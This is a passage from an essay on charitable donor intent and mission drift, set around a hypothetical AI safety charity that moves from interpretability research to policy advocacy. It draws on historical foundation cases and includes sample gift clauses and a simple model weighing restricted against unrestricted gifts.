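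Pablo Eisenberg, a longtime critic of foundations, attacked the change in *Pew's Shift to Charity Status Goes Against What Is Best for the Public* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2003). He called the IRS's reasoning "legal gimmickry" and predicted that Pew would use its new freedom to lobby for its favorite causes while the family kept control. He also suspected that Pew had backed the Barnes Foundation's move partly because donations passing through Pew would count as public support.

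Pew's chief executive, Rebecca Rimel, answered him in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Change in Pew's Structure Is in the Public Interest* (2004). She wrote that family members would soon be a minority on the board, that Pew had not decided to lobby, and that the Barnes project had played no part in its decision to become a charity. The Chronicle had earlier cited the planned Barnes fund as an example of the outside fundraising that helped Pew qualify, though Rimel may be right that the project did not motivate the decision.

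Eisenberg was worried about public accountability, not J. Howard Pew's wishes. The 2003 change gave Pew a new legal form and more ways to pursue its goals, but its politics had moved away from J. Howard Pew's long before. Remaining a private foundation would have given a donor who disliked those politics little reason to feel safer.

### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, whose doctors had diagnosed his paralysis as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight the disease. Millions of people gave small amounts to its annual fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, and the charity spent some of the money on Jonas Salk's vaccine research. In April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. Polio cases in the United States fell from more than 57,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

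In 1958 the charity's leaders, under President Basil O'Connor, extended its work to birth defects, arthritis and other conditions rather than finish caring for its existing patients and close. In the Catawba County dispute, a federal court accepted the change. The charity later took the name of its campaign, the March of Dimes, and concentrated on birth defects and premature babies.

People often cite the March of Dimes as a charity that responded sensibly to success, though its purpose changed more than Ford's or Princeton's did. It moved from one disease to quite different conditions, but it still paid for research and care with small gifts from the public. *Keeping Promises and Meeting Needs* (Tait, 2018) uses a gift to cure polio as its example of a purpose that has become impossible. Donors could see that the vaccine worked, and anyone who cared only about polio could stop giving the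 next year.

Larkfield did the reverse, keeping its purpose and changing its method. This may be harder to defend to donors, even though it sounds like a smaller change. The vaccine gave O'Connor a public reason to do something new, whereas Larkfield's directors are relying on their own forecast. A critic could also say that the March of Dimes survived because its staff and volunteers wanted to keep an organization running. The same suspicion applies to any charity whose directors decide it should do something else.

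### Carnegie's instructions for peace

In December 1910 Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million to the trustees of what became the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to hasten the abolition of war between nations. In the letter setting out the gift, he allowed them "the widest discretion as to the measures and policy" they adopted, as long as they kept working toward that one end. Once nations had abolished war, they were to decide on "the next most degrading remaining evil or evils" and use the money against that, and so on for as long as the fund lasted.

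Carnegie therefore fixed the purpose, left the method open and told the trustees how to choose a new purpose if they achieved the first. In 1917, after the United States entered the First World War, the trustees used their discretion over method to declare that the best way to secure lasting peace was to fight Germany until it was defeated. Carnegie was still alive and had come to favor American entry into the war himself, though a pacifist who admired the endowment might have called the declaration mission drift.

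The trustees have never had to choose the next evil to address, because there are still wars. Carnegie's letter gives them no clear guidance on what to do if they conclude that war cannot be abolished. If Larkfield's directors had his wording on measures, they could move from research to advocacy without asking anyone. That wording would be less useful if they came to believe that neither could succeed.

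The historian Martin Morse Wooster lists Carnegie, Ford and Pew among founders whose foundations ignored their ideals. Carnegie is a doubtful example, because in 1911 he told the trustees of his largest foundation, Carnegie Corporation of New York, that conditions inevitably change and gave them full authority to change the causes they supported. Wooster could reply that permission to choose new causes isn't permission to oppose the founder's beliefs. But by telling the trustees to use their own judgment, Carnegie accepted the risk that they would disagree with him.

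### Foundations that planned to close

Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up the Rosenwald Fund in 1917, and it helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. In 1928 he told its trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He thought that permanent organizations tended to become bureaucratic and perfunctory, and that later generations could pay for their own needs. Tait cites a 1929 essay in which Rosenwald gave the example of a fund that provided a baked potato at each meal for every young woman at Bryn Mawr College. Rosenwald died in 1932, and his fund closed in 1948.

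John M. Olin, who ran a chemicals and munitions company, wanted his foundation to close because he distrusted the people who might control it later. Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation's board had alarmed him. Fleishman quotes James Piereson, who later ran the Olin Foundation, as saying Olin reasoned that if the Ford Foundation could move away from its founding family while a Ford still sat on the board, his own would surely do so after he died. Olin told his trustees to spend the foundation's assets within their working lifetimes, and it stopped making grants in 2005.

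Fleishman thinks donors like Olin learned the wrong lesson from a distorted story. He also worries that if wealthy people stop creating permanent foundations, the country will lose a source of money for new institutions. That loss would matter, because a closed foundation cannot respond to problems that appear later. But Olin's decision doesn't depend on whether the Ford trustees betrayed anyone. He only had to believe that people with different politics might one day control his money, and Henry Ford II's experience gave him some reason to think so.

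### What a safety donor can learn from these cases

Much of the writing about these foundations comes from organizations that want stronger protection for donors. Philanthropy Roundtable cites Ford and Pew as examples of drift toward "progressive agendas." Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors foundations and runs InfluenceWatch, describes Ford similarly. Wooster himself has said that the debate over donor intent is largely ideological. These writers often quote founding documents accurately, but they choose examples that suit their argument.

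Their opponents have interests too. Princeton and Pew were defending their own conduct, and Fleishman is a former foundation executive. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who wrote Inside Philanthropy's article, disclosed that the Ford Foundation had supported some of his work. The documents and dates, which both sides mostly accept, are the safest evidence, and claims about what a founder "really" wanted deserve suspicion.

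These cases don't show how common drift is. Writers remember Ford because of a public resignation and Barnes because of a long court case, but the United States has tens of thousands of foundations that never made the news. Any of them may have followed its founder's wishes for a century or abandoned them without anyone noticing. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to compare grants with founding documents across a random sample of foundations, and they would still have to decide what counts as drift.

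The comparison with AI safety organizations is also weak. Barnes, J. Howard Pew and the Robertsons had died before the disputes over their money, so courts and trustees had to guess what they would have wanted. Most AI safety donors are alive, so a charity can ask them what they want, and they can stop giving. Most of them also gave to an organization that someone else had founded and whose plans were already changing, so they have a weaker claim than Barnes to have defined its purpose.

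The reasons for the changes also differ. Olin feared that strangers with other values would take over his foundation. At MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had led the research themselves before they gave up on it, so a rule to keep out unsympathetic successors would not have stopped them. Donors who wanted the research to continue needed protection against the founders changing their minds.

Buterin's position is closer to Henry Ford II's. Both men were alive to see an organization use a huge fund in ways they disliked, and both objected publicly after losing any power to stop it. But Ford had spent more than thirty years on the board and helped choose the people who outvoted him, while Buterin has never had a formal role at the Future of Life Institute.

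## What does a charity owe its donors beyond the law?

Larkfield could spend its interpretability grant as the agreement requires, stay within the limits on lobbying and still treat its donors badly. Many of them gave without written terms, so they can enforce almost nothing in court. Larkfield's moral duty to them depends on how its directors should weigh four arguments: two about what Larkfield told its donors, one about the people it exists to protect, and one about what it means to give money away.

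### A gift on stated terms is a promise

This argument has three premises. Larkfield told a donor that her money would pay for interpretability research. She gave it on that understanding. People should keep their promises unless the other person releases them or keeping the promise would do serious harm. If all three hold, Larkfield should spend her money on interpretability or ask her to release it.

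A promise can bind a charity morally even if it creates no legal restriction. A director's spoken assurance counts, and it doesn't expire after three years. Some charities also make a promise to all their donors by adopting a code. The *Statement of Donor Rights* (2024), from a fundraising association, includes an assurance that charities will use gifts "for the purposes for which they were given." The statement leaves open whether a donor's purpose is the charity's goal or the method she thought she was funding.

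Larkfield's directors could answer that they and the donor both wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and that research was only a means of doing so. A friend who promises to drive you to the airport along the coast should take another road if the coast road floods. But this reasoning holds only if you didn't care about seeing the coast, and a donor who chose Larkfield over a campaigning group may have cared a great deal that her money went to research. If research has become pointless, Larkfield has a reason to stop doing it, but it still doesn't have the donor's permission to spend the money on something else. It can ask her, and return what is left if she refuses.

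### Donors relied on what they heard

A charity can let donors down even if it promised them nothing. Larkfield knew that people gave because of its research, and its appeals encouraged them to do so. Those donors gave up other uses of the money, such as supporting a university laboratory. Anyone who encourages people to rely on a plan should take reasonable care that those people don't lose by relying on it. So Larkfield should warn donors when the plan is in doubt, and make up the loss to those it failed to warn.

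Donors ought to know that plans change, especially in AI. If charities had to stand by every plan they published, they would publish vague ones, and donors would learn less. That is a good reason not to make Larkfield continue its research, but it doesn't justify failing to tell donors about the change. How much a donor can complain also depends on when she gave. Someone who gave in 2021 expected to fund research, and did. But when someone gave a week before the board's vote, the directors already had a draft budget for a policy office. She was relying on a plan they expected to drop, and they could easily have told her so.

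### The mission comes before the donors

Charities hold money for the people they exist to help, and directors should spend it where they honestly believe it will help those people most. If Larkfield's directors believe advocacy will do more than research to prevent a catastrophe, they would be disloyal to everyone the catastrophe would hurt if they continued the research to please donors. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* raises a similar possibility, in which a donor's views about climate change become outdated while the charity finds strategies it considers more effective.

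Nobody can check the directors' loyalty to the people Larkfield serves. A food bank's clients can complain if it starts printing leaflets instead of giving out food. Larkfield works for everyone alive and for people not yet born, and it can't ask them whether they prefer research to campaigns, so in practice its directors follow their own judgment. A donor who thinks the campaigns will backfire can claim to speak for the same people.

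Someone still has to decide, and the directors have studied the problem for years and are legally responsible for the result. But because the charity's beneficiaries can't question them, they have a stronger duty than a food bank's directors to explain their reasoning.

Directors could plausibly justify breaking a promise to a donor if doing so would clearly prevent human extinction. Moving a few million dollars from research to advocacy has a small and uncertain effect on that risk, and the directors may be wrong about whether it helps or hurts. Every charity that believes strongly in its cause could also argue that the cause outweighs its promises. Safety organizations ask governments and the public to trust their warnings, so they could lose more than they gain if they become known for breaking promises.

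### A completed gift is no longer the donor's

Giving money away means giving up control of it, and donors often take a tax deduction on that basis. People normally have no say in what others do with their own property. On this view, Larkfield may choose to explain itself to past donors, but it owes them nothing beyond what the law requires.

People can own something and still have obligations about how they use it. If you send your nephew $5,000 because he asked for help with tuition, the money is his, but he would wrong you by buying a motorcycle with it. If the money was a birthday gift with no purpose attached, he can buy the motorcycle. The argument from ownership therefore fails against donors who had an understanding with Larkfield, but it succeeds against those who are merely disappointed, and it explains why a charity doesn't owe a refund to everyone who dislikes its new plan.

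### Dead donors and living ones

The older case against donor control mostly concerned donors who had died. In *Fondation*, his 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, Turgot argued that founders can't foresee the effects of their gifts, that later staff lose the founder's zeal, and that society's needs change. He observed that Europe was still full of leper hospitals, though leprosy had almost disappeared. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations, and denied that "ignorant and short-sighted individuals" had any right to bind future generations.

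Turgot, who later ran France's finances, much preferred voluntary subscriptions. He compared subscribers to shareholders who watch how managers spend their money and stop paying if it is misspent. His example was the city of Bayeux, where residents had joined to end begging by finding work for those who could do it and giving alms to those who couldn't. Many of Larkfield's donors are subscribers of this kind, so his article is more useful to them than to directors who want to ignore them. But subscribers can watch a charity only if it tells them what it is doing, and they have little power over one that can live on its reserves.

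In an 1869 essay on endowments (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*), John Stuart Mill suggested protecting a donor's terms for fifty or a hundred years, after which the state could change them. Before then, the state should interfere only to prevent obvious public harm, and not because it had found a better use for the money. Mill argued that progress depends on variety and that a majority in control of every gift would suppress unusual projects. He cited a bequest for an animal hospital, which people mocked although nobody in Europe had founded one. He wrote that an experiment should have latitude "until the trial is complete." The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* predicted that the essay's moderate tone would help a bill to reform endowed schools.

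Mill thought hardly anyone disputed people's freedom to spend their own money on public causes while they were alive. Larkfield's research donors could use his argument for variety, since alignment was once an eccentric interest and six years is a short trial. But he thought a donor's wishes should be protected only for as long as the donor could reasonably foresee, which in AI may be only a few years. He also worried about governments overriding a charity's purposes, whereas Larkfield's own directors want the change.

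Goodwin also argues for variety. She describes restricted gifts as private views of the public good, and argues that no neutral test can separate a timely project from a quixotic one. She therefore expects more from fair procedures than from a better legal standard. Larkfield's donors and directors are unlikely to agree on whether research or advocacy is better, but they might agree on what procedure the directors should follow to change course.

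Three recent books by philosophers assess philanthropy by democratic standards. Rob Reich's *Just Giving* (2018) treats large-scale philanthropy as a form of power that the public should scrutinize, though he thinks foundations can be justified if they fund long-term experiments that governments and markets neglect. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), warns that donors can dominate or patronize the people who depend on them, even when their gifts do good. Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021) examines how private giving can conflict with citizens' authority over shared matters, including the authority of later generations.

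Concerns about later generations hardly apply to gifts made a few years ago by people who can still change their minds. Saunders-Hastings's concern does apply, perhaps more than to dead donors, because a living donor can keep adding demands. Reich's point about using wealth to shape public life applies to a donor who forces Larkfield to keep a laboratory open, but also to Larkfield's directors when they spend donors' money on changing the law.

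### Four donors

Imagine that four people each gave Larkfield $20,000 in the fall of 2025, and the board voted to change strategy the following spring. Ruth wrote that Larkfield should reduce the risk from AI however it thought best. Owen told a director that he wanted to fund only interpretability, and she assured him his money would go to the laboratory. Neither of them wrote this down. Priya read about the research on Larkfield's website and gave without comment. Martin did the same, and now thinks public campaigns will turn AI safety into a partisan fight and make good laws less likely.

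Ruth gave to support the goal, so Larkfield owes her its best judgment about how to reach it and an honest explanation of that judgment. She would have reason to complain if the directors had tried to please other donors by continuing to fund research they considered hopeless.

Owen gave to support interpretability research, and Larkfield made him a promise, so it should spend his money on that research or let him choose what happens to it. Larkfield can easily spend it on interpretability by using it to pay the six remaining researchers. But if Larkfield would have paid them anyway, his gift only frees other money for advocacy, and the director should tell him so.

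Priya's case is the hardest to judge because she never said what she expected. Larkfield made her no promise, and her silence could mean that she trusted the directors or that she assumed the research would continue. What the directors knew in the fall matters most. If they were already planning the change, they should have warned her, and they should now offer to return her money. If the idea came up only in the new year, they owe her only an explanation.

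Martin's belief that the campaigns are harmful doesn't by itself entitle him to a refund. Otherwise any donor who disagreed strongly enough could take back a gift, and charities would find it hard to do anything controversial. He has the same claim as Priya, which depends on what Larkfield said and knew when he gave. Whether or not he is owed a refund, Larkfield should explain its decision and stop using his name in ways that suggest he supports the campaigns. That kind of association was part of Buterin's complaint about the Future of Life Institute. If Martin has good evidence that the campaigns will backfire, the directors should take it seriously because of their mission, just as they should if it came from someone who had never donated.

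To return unspent money, Larkfield needs a way to decide which gifts it has spent. Suppose it raises $8 million a year in unrestricted gifts and treats the oldest gifts as spent first. Its $6 million of unrestricted money then came from the last nine months. If it offered refunds to everyone who gave in that period, and donors took back a quarter of the money, it would lose $1.5 million, enough to pay five people $300,000 each for a year. Larkfield would also need legal advice, because a charity can't freely give its assets to private individuals, and donors may have taken tax deductions for their gifts. It could avoid most of these problems by sending the money to another charity that does the research.

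Ruth may object to any refund for Martin, since it would take money from a plan she supports. Larkfield can't settle this by a donor vote. Weighting votes by dollars given would let the richest donors decide. If each donor had one vote, a majority could override Larkfield's promise to Owen, but only Owen can release Larkfield from it. Larkfield should first keep its specific commitments to each person, whatever the other donors think. The directors can then decide how to spend the rest. A survey would help them learn what donors had expected, but they would still have to make the decision themselves.

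### Five duties

These arguments support five specific duties. The claim that a completed gift is no longer the donor's mostly limits them.

| Duty | Main argument for it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give early notice | Donors relied on the old plan | Directors may explore ideas privately until a change becomes likely |
| Publish the reasons, including internal dissent | The mission comes first, and its beneficiaries can't check the directors | Dissenters may stay anonymous or decline to take part |
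| Keep separate accounts for old commitments | Larkfield made promises | Covers only gifts with terms or clear assurances |
| Offer to redirect or return unspent money | Larkfield made promises, or failed to warn recent donors | Doesn't cover money already spent or freely given |
| Don't raise money on the old record | New donors will rely on the appeal | Larkfield may describe its past work accurately |

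Early notice is the hardest to time. If Larkfield announces that it is reconsidering its research, researchers may leave and donors may stop giving before the board has decided anything. If it waits for the vote, it will have accepted donations for a plan it no longer believes in. A reasonable compromise is to pause appeals for the laboratory once the directors think they will probably change course, and to tell large donors who are about to give. Small donors deserve the same warning, which could be a sentence on the donation page.

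Dissent is worth publishing because a board that has just changed its mind will tend to present the decision as obvious. MIRI included a colleague's disagreement in its announcement, and Larkfield could do the same for any researcher who wanted to explain why they would have stayed with interpretability.

The last duty goes beyond the legal rules on misleading appeals. Suppose Larkfield's next appeal lists its best interpretability papers and asks for help to "continue this work." The papers are real, but a reader would think her donation would fund more of them. The appeal should say how many researchers remain and what share of the budget they use. Larkfield also shouldn't treat its success in research as evidence that it will be good at lobbying, which requires different skills.

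### The Liberty Fund

The American Red Cross had good reasons for its plans after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it explained them badly. It normally paid for large disaster operations from one pool, so that victims of a little-noticed flood could get the same help as victims of a famous one. Its appeals usually asked for money for "this disaster and other disasters." On September 20 it announced a separate account, the Liberty Fund. The charity's president, Bernadine Healy, told staff that the fund would also help the Red Cross prepare for future attacks. She dismissed suggestions that the fund might raise more than it needed and that the gifts belonged in the general pool.

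The Red Cross put this wider purpose on its website, and its phone operators told callers that gifts would help victims of this and similar disasters. But some of its advertisements mentioned only the September 11 attacks, and most newspapers described the fund as money for victims of the attacks. Donors who never read the website had little reason to expect their gifts to be used for anything else.

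In October the charity published a plan to spend about $211 million on victims and their families, $50 million on a blood reserve, and additional money on telephone systems, community programs and future needs. It stopped asking for donations on October 30. McCaffrey (2001) reported in *American Red Cross reverses plan to set aside money* that the fund had collected $543 million and that the charity had meant to keep about $200 million of it for future attacks. Spence, in *At Cross Purposes*, puts the amount for long-term programs at more than $250 million.

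Donors sent several thousand angry emails. At a U.S. House hearing on November 6, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, said that charities must use donations made in response to the attacks only for people who had suffered from them. Spence quotes a congressman who said he didn't care what the appeals had said, because Americans thought the money was going to the victims. Two days later, in testimony published by Tax Notes, the Red Cross still described the fund as covering "other terrorist events that could occur in the near future." The following Monday, according to Time, it offered to return money to any donor who felt deceived. On November 14 it gave up the wider plan and committed the whole fund to people affected by the attacks.

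Donations continued, and by April 30, 2002, the fund had received $967 million (American Red Cross, 2002). The Red Cross expected to give an average of about $121,000 to each of some 3,300 families of people killed or seriously injured. This included about $45,000 for each victim's estate, regardless of financial need. Spence notes that the charity had never before given aid that wasn't tied directly to need.

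The reversal gave donors what they thought they had paid for, but it left less money for everyone else the Red Cross serves. In October the charity had thought that a fraction of the donations would meet the victims' needs. It then had to find ways to spend the rest on the same people, while victims of later disasters got no benefit from it. Writing to donors and letting each choose between the victims, the wider plan and a refund would have been a better remedy, though slow and costly with so many donors. It would have cost almost nothing to state clearly in the September advertisements how the money would be used.

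In June 2002 the Red Cross introduced a program to explain its general fund to donors and confirm how they wanted their gifts used (PBS, 2002). Its chairman, David McLaughlin, told reporters that the Red Cross was "very unlikely" to set up another separate fund, according to CBS News. A separate account helps a charity keep a promise, but it can also lead donors to infer a promise that the charity never intended. Larkfield should open one only when it has made a real commitment about how it will use the gifts, and should state what the account may pay for.

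### No Lean Season

Evidence Action, an anti-poverty charity, handled a smaller change better. Its No Lean Season program made loans to farm laborers in Bangladesh so they could travel to find work during the hungry months before harvest. GiveWell named the program one of its nine top charities at the end of 2017. That year Evidence Action also tested the program at full scale for the first time, lending to more than 40,000 people, and the results showed little effect, according to Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*.

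Evidence Action stopped asking for money for No Lean Season before it decided whether to close the program. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* announced that the two organizations had agreed to remove the program from GiveWell's list of top charities, and that Evidence Action was not seeking more funding for it. The charity kept the program running to finish a second large trial. A GiveWell researcher told NPR that the decision "makes us trust them more" (*Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money*, 2019).

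In January 2019, Evidence Action told the Global Innovation Fund, another of its funders, that people who may have traveled with the program's help had died. It later reported alleged financial misconduct in the Bangladesh operation. The fund suspended its payments and used its right to audit how the charity had spent its money. Evidence Action ended its relationship with the local partner that ran the program, and in June it announced that it would close No Lean Season. Its reasoning was much like the Larkfield directors' argument. It had concluded that the effort needed to rebuild the program could do more good elsewhere, though it didn't claim that the loans were useless.

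GiveWell expected to ask Evidence Action to move the leftover money to Deworm the World, another Evidence Action program and a GiveWell top charity, and both organizations said they would take donors' preferences into account. Deworm the World was a sensible default for people who had given on GiveWell's advice, since they had presumably wanted to fund whatever GiveWell judged most effective. Asking about preferences mattered because this default would have been a much worse fit for someone who cared specifically about seasonal hunger.

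Evidence Action also had trial results to show its donors, and GiveWell could point to an alternative it had already evaluated and recommended. Larkfield would be asking people who paid for research to trust a new policy office with no track record. If donors who gave to support the method don't reply when Larkfield asks what they want, a fairer default would be to send their unspent money to another alignment laboratory.

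## How can funders guard against drift without locking in a failed plan?

After disappointing trial results, Evidence Action and GiveWell had to work out where No Lean Season's leftover money should go. A donor and a charity can agree on this before any money changes hands. But terms strong enough to keep a charity from dropping a good plan may also lock it into a failed plan it would otherwise drop.

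The right terms depend on what the donor is worried about. Eason, in *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts*, gives four reasons why donors restrict gifts. They believe in a cause and a certain way of serving it, want to stop managers from straying, want to preserve their own views on public policy, or enjoy the power the law gives them. A donor who thinks interpretability is the best bet today, but could change her mind, needs a say in any change in strategy. A donor who expects Larkfield's directors to pursue whatever is easiest to fund needs terms they can't alter alone. A donor who trusts the directors and cares only about the goal doesn't need a restriction.

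### Purposes and fallbacks

A purpose clause states what the money is for, and it has to be narrow enough to restrict spending without quickly becoming unworkable. *Changing Donor-Imposed Restrictions* (Sare, 2013) gives the example of a bequest for a soup kitchen in a particular city. If the fund grew, the charity could probably read the bequest as allowing several soup kitchens there, but not a homeless shelter. By the same reasoning, a gift "for alignment research" could still be used if the organization moved from interpretability to mathematical proofs of safety, but it couldn't pay for a press office.

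The donor can also list fallback purposes in order. Her money might go first to interpretability at Larkfield, then to other alignment research there, then to alignment research at another laboratory. Larkfield could follow this list without going to court, because the fallbacks are part of the original gift. That saves money, since the fund usually pays for a cy pres case, according to Sare. The list also applies if the first purpose has become unwise but is still practicable, when a court could not help.

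Deciding when the first purpose has failed is difficult. Directors who make that decision themselves can declare failure as soon as they prefer something else, but requiring them to prove it leads to much the same argument they would have had in court. One solution is to choose fallbacks that the directors have no reason to want. For example, if the money would go to a different laboratory, they gain nothing by declaring the research hopeless.

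A donor can instead require Larkfield to return unspent money. This suits a foundation, but an individual who keeps the right to a refund may lose her tax deduction unless a refund is very unlikely. Requiring Larkfield to send the money to a second charity avoids that problem, and Eason points out that it also gives the second charity a reason to check that Larkfield follows the terms.

The second charity may also be a competitor that complains about every change in Larkfield's budget. It might close or turn to advocacy itself, so the donor should name a charity and also describe the kind she wants. A return or transfer can't recover money that Larkfield has already spent, and directors who expect to lose the balance may hurry to spend it.

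### Notice and consent

A duty to give notice is the least burdensome protection. Larkfield only has to send a letter, and the donor can then object, stop giving or seek legal advice while she still has time. But a duty to report any "material change" can lead to disputes about what is material, and a charity that changes slowly may never think it has reached that point.

Measuring change from a fixed date works better. Suppose Larkfield had to write to the donor once its alignment staff fell 25% below the 24 it had when she gave. If it moved one researcher off alignment every two months, the sixth move would trigger the letter, ten months after the first. She would still have more than two years to sue under a three-year limit. If Larkfield compared its staff only with the previous quarter, the drop would never be large enough to report.

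A consent clause gives the donor a power that notice alone does not, because Larkfield cannot use the money for a new purpose unless she agrees. The law already lets a living donor release a restriction, so the clause is useful mainly for the details it adds, such as how long she has to answer and who decides if she has died. Naming a substitute matters in New York, where a nonprofit corporation seeking cy pres must notify the donor, if available, or anyone she named in the gift instrument to act for her. Sare notes that this rule excludes her executors and heirs.

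Requiring the donor's consent has drawbacks for both sides. She has to study a question that Larkfield's directors have worked on for months, and Larkfield may lose time while she does. She could also use her veto to ask for something unrelated, such as a seat on the board. The clause works badly if she is too busy to reply or too attached to the research to judge it fairly.

### Installments, deadlines and renewals

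Instead of giving $4 million at once, a donor can promise $1 million a year, subject to a review of Larkfield's work before each payment. She can then withhold the money she hasn't paid without a lawsuit. The agreement should state that later payments depend on the review, because otherwise Larkfield might treat them as a firm pledge. MIRI's anonymous donor of 2021 couldn't withhold later payments because the donor handed over all the tokens at the start.

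Reviews make it harder for Larkfield to hire, because good researchers may turn down a job with only a year's funding. A manager who knows that the next payment depends on optimism may also hide her doubts about the research, which are what the donor wanted to find out. In a better review, the donor would ask what Larkfield had learned and whether it still believed in the plan, and would not immediately cut off the staff if the honest answer was no.

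A spending deadline limits how long money can outlast the reasons for giving it. Rosenwald and Olin set deadlines decades away, but a gift to AI safety might need a deadline of two or three years. The deadline doesn't control what Larkfield spends the money on before then, and it can encourage waste in the final months. It also prevents Larkfield from building reserves, which it may need if other donors leave.

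Short, renewable general support avoids most of the drafting. A donor gives Larkfield unrestricted money for a year or two, then decides whether to give again based on what it did. Larkfield can change its plan as soon as it finds a better one, and the donor can lose at most one grant to a change she dislikes. This works well if the donor pays attention and Larkfield needs her money. It fails if Larkfield has large reserves, as MIRI did when it chose its new strategy, and it forces Larkfield to spend more time raising money.

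### Enforcers and board seats

A donor can write a right to sue into the agreement. The foundation that sued the University of Bridgeport lost partly because it had not done so. But courts may not honor the right everywhere. Philanthropy Roundtable counts only three states (Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina) with statutes that expressly let donors enforce their gifts. In other states, some courts have let a donor sue if the money would otherwise pass to another charity or back to the donor, and some have required only that the gift be conditional on a certain use.

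The drafters of UPMIFA once considered giving donors this right. Their October 2002 draft, reprinted by Philanthropy Roundtable, covered gifts of more than $500,000 or more than 5 percent of the charity's assets, and ended the right 30 years after the last donation. A donor could enforce only the restriction on her own gift and couldn't challenge the board's other decisions. The drafters dropped the section, but a donor and a charity could include these limits in a private agreement. The limits would protect Larkfield from a donor who wanted to use lawsuits to control the whole organization.

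A named enforcer, such as a retired researcher or another charity, can act when the donor can't. To use that power, the enforcer needs to be able to see Larkfield's accounts and pay a lawyer.

A board seat gives a funder earlier information than any of these terms, because directors see a new strategy while it is still a draft, though a small donor can't expect a seat. A director also has to act in the charity's interest, not the funder's, and a single director is easily outvoted. Henry Ford II's seat didn't stop the Ford Foundation from moving away from his views. Several seats would give a funder more power, but then Larkfield could drift because the funder changed its mind.

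### A sample clause

The clause below is for a gift to Larkfield's alignment research. Dr. Lee and the Ashdown Laboratory are invented.

> Larkfield shall use this grant only for technical research on AI alignment. It shall notify the donor in writing at least 30 days before its board votes on reducing that research, and within 30 days if fewer than 18 of its staff are doing it. It may use unspent money for another way of reducing the risk from advanced AI only if the donor agrees in writing or, if she has died or does not answer within 60 days, if Dr. Lee agrees. If Larkfield stops the research without that agreement, or still holds any of the grant on December 31, 2029, it shall transfer the balance to the Ashdown Laboratory or, if Ashdown no longer does alignment research, to another public charity that does. The donor, Dr. Lee and Ashdown may each enforce these terms in court.

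Larkfield doesn't risk the grant by asking to move the money to advocacy. If the donor refuses, Larkfield can keep paying its six remaining researchers from the grant. It loses the balance only if it stops the research or runs out of time.

The clause doesn't solve the fungibility problem, because Larkfield could use the grant to pay researchers it would have paid anyway. The donor could require Larkfield to spend a minimum amount on research overall, but that would restrict other people's gifts as well as hers. If she gives through a donor-advised fund, the sponsoring charity has to adopt the terms. A private foundation that agrees to advocacy must still avoid earmarking the grant for lobbying.

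### When is a restriction worth having?

An invented calculation shows what these terms are trading off. Suppose a dollar of Larkfield's research produces 1 unit of value. If Larkfield later switches to advocacy, the same dollar produces 2 units if the switch is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the switch is right. An unrestricted dollar is then worth

2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 1.6*p*.

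A strictly restricted dollar stays in research and is always worth 1. The two options are equal when *p*, the chance that the switch is right, is 0.375, so a strict restriction is better only when *p* is lower.

With a consent clause, the result depends on the donor's judgment. Suppose she judges correctly 80 percent of the time, whether the switch is good or bad. If the switch is good, she approves it with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the money in research, for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If it is bad, she blocks it with probability 0.8, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. If good and bad switches are equally likely, the average result with the clause is 1.34.

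| Chance that the switch is right | Unrestricted | Strict restriction | Consent clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.62 |

The consent clause is best when *p* is between about 13 and 71 percent. Above that, the charity is right so often that the donor's mistaken refusals do more harm than her correct ones prevent. At *p* = 0.5, the clause beats an unrestricted gift only if she is right more than 62.5 percent of the time, and if she decided by coin toss, the clause would be worth 1.1.

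Here *p* is the chance that Larkfield's directors are right, given that they have decided to switch, not the chance that advocacy is generally better than research. A donor who respects their judgment should therefore set *p* higher than her own first guess about advocacy, or lower if she thinks they are chasing easier money.

The example assumes that bad advocacy is merely less useful than research, but donors like Martin, who fear that public campaigns will make good laws less likely, think it does harm. If a wrong switch were worth −1 instead of 0.4, a strict restriction would be the better choice whenever *p* was below two-thirds. But research may also lose value once the directors have stopped believing in it and the best researchers have left. If restricted research were worth only 0.5, with the original numbers for advocacy, a strict restriction would be better only if *p* were below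 about 6 percent.

The calculation also leaves out delay. At *p* = 0.5, the consent clause loses its advantage over an unrestricted gift if waiting for an answer destroys more than a sixth of the advocacy's value. A donor is also unlikely to be equally good at recognizing good and bad switches. If she blocked 95 percent of the bad ones but approved only half of the good ones, the clause would be worth about 1.24, barely more than an unrestricted gift.

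The model also leaves out things that are hard to quantify, including legal fees, other donors and substitution between budgets. It assumes that a broken promise does no harm if the new plan turns out well. It compares only one laboratory's research with its advocacy, although a donor who refuses the switch could fund a better laboratory instead. The numbers are useful mainly for identifying which assumption a donor and a charity disagree about.

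### Studies of restricted and unrestricted gifts

Fundraisers often assume that donors give more if they can choose where the money goes. *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University* (Eckel, Herberich and Meer, 2014) tested this at Texas A&M University in December 2013. The researchers randomly divided former students who had given in 2012 but not yet in 2013 into two groups of 5,300. Both groups received an email asking for a gift to the alumni association's annual fund. One group's email had an extra sentence telling donors they could direct some or all of their gift to the college where they had studied.

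| | Annual fund only | Option to direct |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Average gift among those who gave | $245.67 | $328.01 |
| Average raised per person asked | $20.49 | $28.10 |

The option made almost no difference to how many people gave, but donors who had it gave about a third more on average. Only 11 of those 454 donors used it, and they directed about 2 percent of the money raised in their group. The association therefore raised about $40,000 more and kept nearly all of it unrestricted.

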